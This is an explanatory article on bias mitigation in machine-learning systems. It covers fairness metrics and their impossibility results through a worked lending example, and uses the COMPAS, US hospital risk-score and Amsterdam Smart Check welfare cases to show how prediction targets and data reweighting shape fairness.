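# Where bias mitigation is placed in AI development, and who decides what counts as fair

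## The stages of AI development and the main measures of fairness

Bias mitigation means changing an AI system, or the way people build it, to reduce unfair differences in how it treats groups of people. The systems at issue mostly score or sort people, for example by estimating whether a borrower will repay, whether a job applicant merits an interview, or whether a defendant will be arrested again. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. Unfair differences can arise without anyone intending them, because a system that learns from past records tends to reproduce the patterns in them.

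Withholding the protected attribute from a system rarely prevents bias, because other inputs, known as proxies, carry much of the same information. A postcode is one example. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects this approach, called "fairness through unawareness", for that reason. Someone therefore has to decide at which stage of development to intervene and what would count as success.

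### Points of intervention

A developer, the organisation that builds a system, first decides what the system should predict. A bank that wants reliable borrowers, for example, has to choose an outcome it can look up, such as repayment in full within three years. The developer then gathers past cases and labels each with its outcome. In training, a learning algorithm adjusts a model until its predictions fit the labelled cases as closely as possible, as measured by a numerical objective the developer has chosen. The model usually produces a score rather than a decision, so somebody has to set the threshold above which an applicant gets the loan. Finally, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions and often a customer of the developer, applies it to people who may differ from those in the training data. The deployer ought to monitor the results. These decisions also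 affect later development, because this year's loans become training data for the next model, and that data can't show whether the applicants the bank turned down would have repaid.

Someone who wants fairer results can step in at any of these points, but researchers have mostly worked on the middle ones. They sort their methods by timing. Pre-processing changes the training data before the model learns from it, for instance by giving some cases more weight. In-processing changes the training objective or procedure, often by adding a penalty that grows with the gap between groups. Post-processing leaves the finished model unchanged and adjusts its outputs or decision thresholds. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on such methods, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing. Seventy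 combined more than one.

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) sets out the practical consequences of this division. Pre-processing requires access to the data. In-processing builds fairness into what the model learns, but it takes more computation, depends on the type of model and requires access to the training itself. Post-processing works on any trained model, even one whose internals nobody can inspect, so a deployer who bought the system could in principle do it alone.

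However, the scheme leaves out the first and last stages. Neither reweighting the training data nor moving a threshold changes the choice of what to predict. Hort and colleagues also restricted their survey to classification from tabular data, meaning rows of recorded facts about people. That scope suits credit and hiring models much better than chatbots.

### A lender and two groups

Suppose a lender scores 400 applicants, 200 from each of two groups, and sorts them into bands. Within each band, applicants from both groups are equally likely to repay, but the groups are spread differently across the bands.

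| Score band | Share who repay | Group A: applicants (of whom repay) | Group B: applicants (of whom repay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 120 (96) | 40 (32) |
| Middle | 50% | 40 (20) | 30 (15) |
| Low | 10% | 40 (4) | 130 (13) |
| All | | 200 (120) | 200 (60) |

The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome, is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The lender approves everyone in the high band and nobody else. It gets 79% of its decisions right, because 128 of the people it approves repay and 188 of those it refuses would not have repaid.

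| Result of approving the high band | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (approved, out of all applicants) | 60% | 20% |
| True positive rate, TPR (approved, out of those who would repay) | 80% | 53% |
| False positive rate, FPR (approved, out of those who would not repay) | 30% | 6% |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (repay, out of those approved) | 80% | 80% |

Whether this lender is fair depends on the row one looks at.

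Demographic parity holds when each group is selected at the same rate. The lender's selection rates of 60% and 20% are far from equal. A common measure of the gap is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Here it is 0.33, and the US four-fifths rule flags anything below 0.8. The ratio is unreliable for small groups. If a firm interviews five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance alone could easily have produced it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed cut-offs raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that account for group size.

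Hardt and colleagues raised a more basic objection. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in group A and at random in group B, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. And if 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay, a lender that approved exactly those people would fail the measure.

Their alternative compares only people with the same true outcome. Equal opportunity holds when the groups have the same true positive rate, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalized odds also requires the groups to have the same false positive rate. The lender fails both tests because it refuses 28 of the 60 people in group B who would repay, but only 24 of the 120 in group A. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would pass both, and Hardt and colleagues count it as a merit that better prediction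 can bring a lender closer to passing.

A score is calibrated when it means the same probability of the outcome in every group, and the example assumes this of the lender's scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical reason to want calibration: if a score of 80% meant 80% for one group and 60% for the other, anyone using it would have an incentive to treat the two groups differently. A related measure, predictive parity, requires equal positive predictive value among those selected. Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity. If the lender had also approved the middle band, its scores would have been just as calibrated, but 73% of approved applicants in group A would have repaid, compared with 67% in group B, because more of group B's approvals would have come from the middle band.

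All of these measures compare groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed individual fairness, which instead requires that similar people receive similar treatment, with similarity measured for the task at hand. Someone has to define that similarity measure, which is hard. Individual fairness can also conflict with group parity. If the lender equalised its approval rates by using a lower threshold for group B, two applicants with the same score could get different answers.

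### Why the measures conflict

Which row matters is ultimately a moral question, and it became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their arrests over the following two years, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among people who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. Among people who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had been labelled low risk. In lending, a positive prediction brings the person a loan, but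 here it harms them, so the false positives drew most of the anger.

The company, now called Equivant, denied any bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the reporters used statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates, and points to predictive parity instead. ProPublica's own tables support the claim of predictive parity fairly well. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how the reporters had assembled their data, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the predictive values but barely changes the error rates, so ProPublica's central finding stands, and both sides were reporting real properties of the same scores.

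Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both could be right. Write p for a group's base rate. Among the people selected, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false positives are also FPR × (1 − p) of the group, and the true positives TPR × p. Putting these together gives an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision with some true positives:

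FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For the lender's group A this is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30. For group B it is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.53 = 0.06. Both match the table. Now suppose that the lender keeps the positive predictive value the same in both groups and also manages to equalise the true positive rates. The only term still free to differ is p/(1 − p), and it is three and a half times as large in group A, so group A's false positive rate must be three and a half times as large too. In the COMPAS data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova concluded that when base rates differ, an instrument with predictive parity cannot have equal false positive and equal false negative rates. (There are degenerate exceptions, such as a lender so cautious that nobody it approves ever defaults.)

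Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They asked for calibration within each group, and for the people who share a true outcome to have the same average score in both groups. The heart of the proof takes a few lines in the lender's case. If scores are calibrated, the scores in group A must add up to 120, the number of people who repay, and those in group B to 60. Let y be the average score of people who repay and x the average of those who do not, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. Then

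80x + 120y = 120 and 140x + 60y = 60.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the lender knows in advance exactly who will repay. The lender's actual scores average 0.73 for repayers in group A and 0.57 for repayers in group B. Under the theorem, no scoring method can meet all the conditions unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this applies to human scoring too, which people often miss when they treat the conflict as a defect of algorithms.

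Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration and equalized odds. A calibrated score has to average 60% in group A and 30% in group B, so the scores cannot have the same distribution in both, as demographic parity requires. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, so the selection rates are 0.6 × TPR + 0.4 × FPR in group A and 0.3 × TPR + 0.7 × FPR in group B. Those rates are equal only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the lender's decisions are no better than chance. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove more generally that when base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one satisfies any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, each applied to the whole distribution of scores. They also note that researchers on educational and employment tests proposed rival definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s,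 and showed that the definitions could not all hold together.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern exact equality, which hardly anyone demands in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Because "nearly" is a matter of degree, a score can still come somewhat close to meeting all the conditions when its predictions are imperfect and the base rates differ.

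In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of error rates and predictive values that are arithmetically possible when groups may differ by a given tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found many, as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than about 20 points. They then tested on five real datasets whether one could select a given share of the people, with 30% of the selections wrong, and still keep the groups close on false positives, false negatives and predictive value together. This was possible at any selection size when predicting employment from US census data on New York. For a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the base rates were 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban ones, no selection size worked. These results show only whether such selections exist. The program that searched for them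 knew everyone's true outcome, which no lender does, and a model trained on ordinary data might never find them.

Bell and colleagues also found that scarcity helps, but the lender example gives reason to be a little wary of that finding. Suppose the lender has money for only 20 loans and draws names at random from the high band. It would expect to make 15 loans in group A and 5 in group B, of which 12 and 4 would be repaid. The true positive rates are now 10% and 7%, the false positive rates 4% and 1%, and the predictive values 80% each. All three gaps are within five points, mainly because the lender refuses almost everyone. The impact ratio is still 0.33, meaning that an applicant from group A is three times as likely to get a loan.

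A more substantial way round this conflict relies on the difference between a score and the decision based on it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) showed that calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates. The lender could do this by making its scores in group B less precise. It pools the high band, nearly all of the middle band and about a sixth of the low band into a set of 90 people, of whom 48 repay, and gives them all a score of 53%. The remaining 110 get 11%. These scores are still calibrated, in that 53% of the first set do repay. If the lender then approves everyone above 50%, whatever their group, both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. However, accuracy in group B falls from 82% to 73%, and only 53% of the approved applicants there repay, against 80% in group A. This is consistent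 with Chouldechova's identity, because the decisions no longer satisfy predictive parity.

The same decisions help show how much of the original disparity was unavoidable. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the gap in selection rates, plus the larger of the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR minus FPR. TPR minus FPR measures how well the decisions separate people who repay from people who do not. In group A it is 0.5 both before and after the blurring, so the minimum is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 points. The original policy had gaps of 40 and 27 points, 67 in all. The blurred policy has a selection gap of 15 points and no gap in error rates, so its total equals the minimum. Most of the original disparity on these two measures was therefore avoidable and resulted from the lender's policy.

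Reducing one fairness gap does not always widen another. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) studied scores that are calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily in each group. They proved that miscalibration between groups and differences in average score among people with the same outcome, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total. This total is the mean squared error of the scores (the average squared distance between a score and what happened, counted as 1 or 0) multiplied by a term for how unevenly the groups are divided between the two outcomes. For the lender, the mean squared error is 0.146. Group A makes up 67% of those who repay and 36% of those who do not, a difference of 0.30, so the total is about 0.044. An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to the other, and one that makes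 the scores less accurate enlarges the total. In tests on the COMPAS data and other standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many mitigation methods enlarged it in this way. A gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other in this total, so a small total does not prove that the gaps are small.

Better prediction can narrow the gaps between groups. Suppose the lender obtains a new kind of record, such as rent payments, and uses it to identify ten people in group B's low band, eight of whom will repay. It moves those ten to the high band and rescores the other 120 at about 4%. Group B's selection rate rises from 20% to 25%, and its true positive rate rises from 53% to 67%. The gap in false positive rates narrows slightly, and no gap on any of these measures widens. The predictive values stay at 80% in both groups, and overall accuracy rises from 79% to 80.5%.

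Base rates can also change. The theorems treat them as fixed, but people respond to the rules applied to them, and an applicant who believes a good record will count has more reason to build one. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that when behaviour can respond in this way, a designer can construct rules with both equal error rates and equal predictive values, even for groups that face quite different costs. The result is theoretical and depends on people reacting to incentives as the model assumes.

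Passing these tests does not prove that a system is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is that if the two groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, satisfying any finite list of criteria that compare those data still leaves some other criterion violated. Most of the measures above, with demographic parity the main exception, also compare decisions with a recorded outcome, which may be wrong. In Broward County, the recorded outcome was arrest. If the police arrest members of one group more readily than members of another for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to the arrest record and still overstate how often that group offends.

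## Bias as a design problem, starting with what the system is asked to predict

Treating bias as a design problem means holding the people who build a system partly responsible for it. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum argued for this in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), well before machine learning was in wide use. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminated against some people in favour of others, and they sorted biases by source. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. For example, an airline booking system can't fit every flight on one screen, so its rule for ranking flights favours some airlines over others. Emergent bias appears only in use, as when a bank installs a cash machine with written instructions in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read. Friedman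 and Nissenbaum wanted freedom from bias to be a criterion of good design, alongside reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

This was a change for technologists, who had mostly regarded values as outside their work and a matter for laws and company policies, as *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) recounts.

When machine-learning researchers took up the idea, they tended to shrink it to a numerical constraint. In a typical version, the developer looks for the model f that will

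minimise error(f), subject to gap(f) ≤ ε.

Here the error is the share of cases in which the model's prediction differs from the label, the gap is the difference between groups on a measure such as the true positive rate, and ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. The formula is useful because a computer can solve it, for loans and parole decisions alike. But the developer must already have chosen the labels, and if they are wrong, the error is wrong and so are most versions of the gap. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) complain that mitigation in practice often means enforcing a somewhat arbitrary measure on an existing system, and warn that this often has little practical effect and can even widen the gap.

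### Turning an aim into a target

Most projects start with an aim too vague to compute. An employer wants good sales staff, perhaps meaning personable people. Nobody keeps records of how personable people are, so the employer settles for predicting each applicant's sales figures. The outcome a model learns to predict is called its target variable. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) uses the term "problem formulation" for the work of turning a vague aim into a target variable.

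The choice of what to predict can affect fairness in several ways. The chosen quality may be unevenly spread between groups, in which case another target might have served an employer just as well with a smaller gap. The records may also be less accurate for one group, as arrest records can be. This kind of systematic error in recorded outcomes is called label bias, and it is hard to catch because developers usually test a model against labels from the same source. Finally, the available data may predict the target less well for one group, so the model makes more mistakes about its members.

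One author spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large US internet company to see how people make this choice in practice. A subsidiary sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. Its project manager hoped to improve the leads' quality so that dealers would keep buying them. After some argument, the staff agreed that a good lead was someone whom the particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their approval records, however, so the team had almost no data on whom they financed. The company did have a rough credit score range for about a tenth of its leads, and market analysis suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The team therefore tried to predict whether someone's score was above 500. The data scientist could do little better than chance for people with scores near 500, and the company eventually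 halted the project.

Each step was sensible given the available data. Passi and Barocas report that people on such projects rarely consider ethics explicitly when they define the problem, which is understandable because no single step looks like an ethical decision. But if the model had worked, the company would have been sorting people by credit score, though it had only set out to send dealers better leads.

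### When cost stood in for medical need

A similarly convenient choice did more damage in US health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, they rely on commercial software to pick out the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the software's risk scores for its programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

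Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Across the range of scores, they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The software did not use race as an input. Its bias came from its target, because the manufacturer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. Using cost to measure need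 therefore introduced label bias, and a model that predicted cost accurately would understate how ill Black patients were.

The usual checks would have missed this bias. The scores were well calibrated to cost. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, which made the system appear to serve them well. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with how ill patients were.

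They then asked two separate questions, which later accounts often conflate. The first was how far the selection departed from need. To estimate this, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on knowing how ill the patients actually were and did not involve a new model.

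To find out what a different target would do, they also trained three new models in the same way, again without using race, and tested them on patients whose records they had held back from training.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
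| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share but found fewer of the most expensive patients. The new share was still far below 46.5%, so *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) is mistaken in stating that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share from 17.7% to that level.

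The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then replaced cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Since the inputs and the training procedure stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the target was the main cause. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases can be fixed without any special fairness technique.

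The new target also has weaknesses. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who have trouble seeing a doctor may go undiagnosed. Neither target measures who would gain most from the programme; health systems assume the sickest patients would. A later tool, AEquity, can help choose among candidate targets, but someone still has to think of the candidates and collect them. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, its developers used 1,024 patient records to pick the least biased of the same three labels.

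### Finding the cause before choosing the remedy

Black and colleagues want other developers to work as the health-care researchers did. They call their approach pipeline-aware. The pipeline is the whole series of choices from deciding to use AI to monitoring it in use. A team that finds a disparity first asks which of those choices could have caused it. The team then changes the suspected choice, retrains the model and measures again, repeating these steps until the result is acceptable. Testing continues after the system goes into use. If a team had instead forced the hospital's cost model to select more Black patients, the totals might have improved, but the model would still have ranked patients within each group by cost.

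The hard part is guessing the cause. Even professional investigators may search only one part of the pipeline. Those examining the lender Upstart, for example, only tried different sets of inputs. Black and colleagues also tested 37 students on a graduate course, who had all taken at least one class in machine learning. The students heard a 45-minute lecture on how choices along the pipeline cause harm, then chose a field in small groups and had 30 minutes to name a prediction task, a harm, its likely causes and some remedies.

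Many students struggled with the first step. In a group working on organ transplants, some described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would. A group studying child welfare attributed harm to Black communities to the software having only three racial categories, but could not plausibly explain how that would raise Black families' risk scores. They proposed picking the training cases at random. Others blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more, which may be right but gives a developer little to act on.

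The exercise was small and short, had no comparison group, and gave the students no real system to examine. It is decent evidence that a lecture is not enough, but weaker evidence about experienced teams. Black and colleagues do report similar trouble among practitioners they have worked with. Finding the source of bias also takes access as well as skill. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias they found because they had the software's inputs, its target and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get.

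### The institution around the model

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that much of this work starts in the wrong place, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as criminal justice, and a model is only one part of such a system. Suppose a developer guarantees that a risk score, used with certain thresholds, will keep racial disparity in pre-trial detention below some limit. Judges usually receive the score as a recommendation. If a judge follows it only sometimes, or overrides it more readily for some defendants than for others, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the model is the same. A score for dangerousness may also lead judges to give more weight to keeping people locked up, relative to other purposes of sentencing such as rehabilitation and deterrence.

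The hospital's doctors had the chance to correct the software's bias, but they corrected very little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the rates it actually used, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each band.

Selbst and colleagues also object that developers who start with a model and gradually account for more of its context never ask whether to build it at all. They advise particular caution where people still dispute what fairness means or where the setting is too complicated to model.

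That advice is easiest to follow where an institution can do without a score. A hospital with too few places has to choose among its patients somehow, and it can choose better or worse. Doctors choosing unaided also rely on some idea of need, which may be harder to inspect than a target variable. Selbst and colleagues still see a role for design, but they ask designers to include people and institutions in what they analyse. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) develop this point by arguing that large organisations cannot function unless their staff work from simplified pictures of one another's jobs, so the useful question is which omissions do harm. They look for harmful omissions at four levels, from the algorithm up to laws and public institutions, and apply the method to a public employment service's tender for a recommender system.

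The decision whether to build also needs revisiting as a project changes. Anyone asked to approve the car-finance project at the start would have been judging a goal of "better leads", with no mention of a credit score of 500. Despite their slip over the figures, Ragnedda and Ruiu make a good case that an audit may certify the wrong objective if it begins after the objective has been set. They want auditors to establish who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation.

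A 2026 paper in the journal *MIS Quarterly* goes further, proposing that organisations manage fairness continuously, as they do cybersecurity. Its co-author Jing Tian explained the scheme to Livingston (2026) in *Q&A*. Organisations would divide each system into its data, its model and the rules that turn predictions into decisions. AI agents would monitor each part for emerging disparities, then propose and test changes. People would decide which disparities mattered and approve the remedies. A central team would set minimum standards, with stricter human oversight where more was at stake.

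Continuous monitoring suits emergent bias, which nobody can find before a system is in use. The comparison with cybersecurity fits less well because security staff can usually agree on what counts as a break-in, whereas Tian starts from the premise that people hold conflicting ideas of fairness. Monitoring also depends on what an organisation chooses to measure. If the hospital's agents had compared risk scores only with costs, they would have found close agreement for both Black and white patients and reported no problem.

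## Changing the training data

Changing the target removed most of the bias in the hospital software because the hospital also had records of how ill its patients were. Many developers have only one usable target, such as past hiring decisions, and suspect it reflects unfair treatment. They can keep that target and alter the training data.

The crudest change is to delete the protected attribute, but this often achieves little. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) reports tests of this approach. In one, a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of questions, was trained on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The share of men it predicted to be high earners was 16.5 percentage points higher than the share of women. Without the sex column, the gap was 16.7 points. In Dutch census data on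 professions, deleting the column halved the gap, but 17.9 points remained. Kamiran and Calders therefore developed methods that keep the attribute during training and use it to rebalance the data.

### Weights, samples and labels

Reweighing gives each training case a weight that depends on its group and its outcome:

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Each weight is the share of applicants who would have a given combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. Half of the lender's applicants belong to group B, and 45% of all applicants repay. If group and outcome were unrelated, 22.5% of all applicants would be repayers from group B. The actual figure is 15%, so each of those repayers gets a weight of 0.225/0.15, or 1.5.

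| Applicants in the training data | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 120 | 0.75 | 90 |
| Group A, defaulted | 80 | 1.375 | 110 |
| Group B, repaid | 60 | 1.5 | 90 |
| Group B, defaulted | 140 | 0.79 | 110 |

Both groups now have a weighted repayment rate of 45%. During training, a mistake about a repayer in group B counts twice as much as a mistake about a repayer in group A.

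How far this changes the lender's decisions depends on the model's inputs. Suppose the only input is the score band, and the lender approves anyone with an estimated chance of repayment above 50%. Training on the weighted data moves the estimates for the three bands from 80%, 50% and 10% to 75%, 49% and 14%. The lender still approves only the high band, so no decisions change. If the inputs also include a postcode that reveals each applicant's group, the model will estimate 66% for group B's middle band and 35% for group A's. The lender then approves group B's middle band too, and the group's selection rate rises from 20% to 35%, against 60% in group A. Reweighing therefore works through proxies, such as the postcode, for the attribute that defines the groups. Kamiran and Calders did not want the finished model to use the attribute itself, partly because that could expose its owner to legal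 claims of reverse discrimination, but a model with good proxies can do much the same thing.

Some learning algorithms can't use weights, but resampling produces the same balance by repeating some cases and leaving out others. The lender would draw 90 cases from group A's 120 repayers and 110 from its 80 defaulters, then resample the rest of the table the same way. In a variant called preferential sampling, the developer repeats or removes borderline cases first, on the theory that discrimination affects those most.

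A third method, relabelling, changes the recorded outcomes. A preliminary model ranks everyone by their chance of a good outcome. The developer then marks the lowest-ranked repayers in group A as defaulters, and the same number of the highest-ranked defaulters in group B as repayers, until the groups' repayment rates match. The lender would have to change 30 labels in each group. Kamiran and Calders call this "rather intrusive", but relabelling and preferential sampling gave the best results in their tests. On the US census data, preferential sampling cut the decision tree's gap from 16.5 points to 3.3 and its accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%.

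All three methods aim for data in which group and outcome are unrelated, which amounts to demographic parity in the training set. This makes sense if the recorded difference comes from discrimination. Kamiran and Calders give the example of an employment agency whose records show companies systematically favouring white men for board positions. It makes less sense if only 30% of group B really would repay, because the weighted data then no longer match the real applicants, and equalising approval rates reduces accuracy. Kamiran and Calders proved a general result about this loss of accuracy. For the lender, it means that even with perfect knowledge of who would repay, approving 45% of each group would require 60 wrong decisions out of 400: refusing 30 repayers in group A and approving 30 defaulters in group B. They think the loss can be justified, because the law may forbid a bank to use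 ethnicity as a stand-in for risk even when it predicts risk well. That view is defensible, but it is a moral and legal judgement that a developer accepts by using the formula.

### Hiding the group in a new description

Learned representations replace the inputs altogether. Rich Zemel and colleagues proposed an influential version in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). Their method describes each person by how closely they resemble each of a small set of artificial typical cases, called prototypes. The algorithm chooses the prototypes to balance three aims. On average, the two groups should resemble each prototype equally, so that the description reveals little about group membership. The description should also preserve as much of the original information as possible and predict the outcome.

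The new descriptions are attractive because an organisation could share them instead of the original records. If the descriptions had exactly the same distribution in both groups, any model that used only them would select both groups at the same rate, whatever its developer intended. In practice the distributions match only approximately, and a sufficiently powerful model may still be able to predict who belongs to which group.

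A good match also hides real differences between the groups. Suppose the lender's new description has only two values, and the better one must go to 60% of each group. In group A, it goes to the high band, where 80% repay. In group B, it goes to the high band, the middle band and 50 people from the low band, and about 43% of all these people repay. A model given only the new description has to give everyone with the better value the same estimate, a 62% chance of repaying. That is too low for group A and much too high for group B.

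### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government tried reweighting on a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because an algorithm in the national childcare benefits system had helped to produce false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by several news organisations, describes how the city tried to do better. Caseworkers were referring suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified.

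The model, called Smart Check, scored each application on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains why this data was questionable. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, so any prejudice among its staff could have entered the data.

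The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, meaning the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It reasoned that unwarranted investigations harm people and that groups should bear this burden equally. Accounts of the case sometimes confuse this measure with the false positive rate, which divides the same number by only the people in the group who did not merit investigation. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model show how much the choice of measure matters.

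| First model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of all applicants) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group who did not merit investigation. From these figures, that proportion works out to about 40% among non-Dutch applicants and 53% among Dutch ones, so the gap between the groups is much smaller on the city's measure than on the false positive rate. The city's measure is also sensitive to label bias. If investigators found fault too readily with non-Dutch applicants, some wrongful flags would have counted as correct and been left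 out of it.

Welfare clients objected before the city had tested the model. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and other representatives, heard about the plan in late 2021 and called for an end to it in March 2022. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered inputs such as year of birth discriminatory and thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. It also objected to the use of algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project.

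In May 2022 the city ran the first model on recent applications, and staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

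To correct the model, the developers gave more weight to Western nationals who had merited investigation and to non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to everyone else. Since nationality was not an input to the model, the weights could act only through inputs related to it. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal, but the change widened the gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the data by nationality would not protect narrower groups such as migrant women. The city was more confident, stating in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

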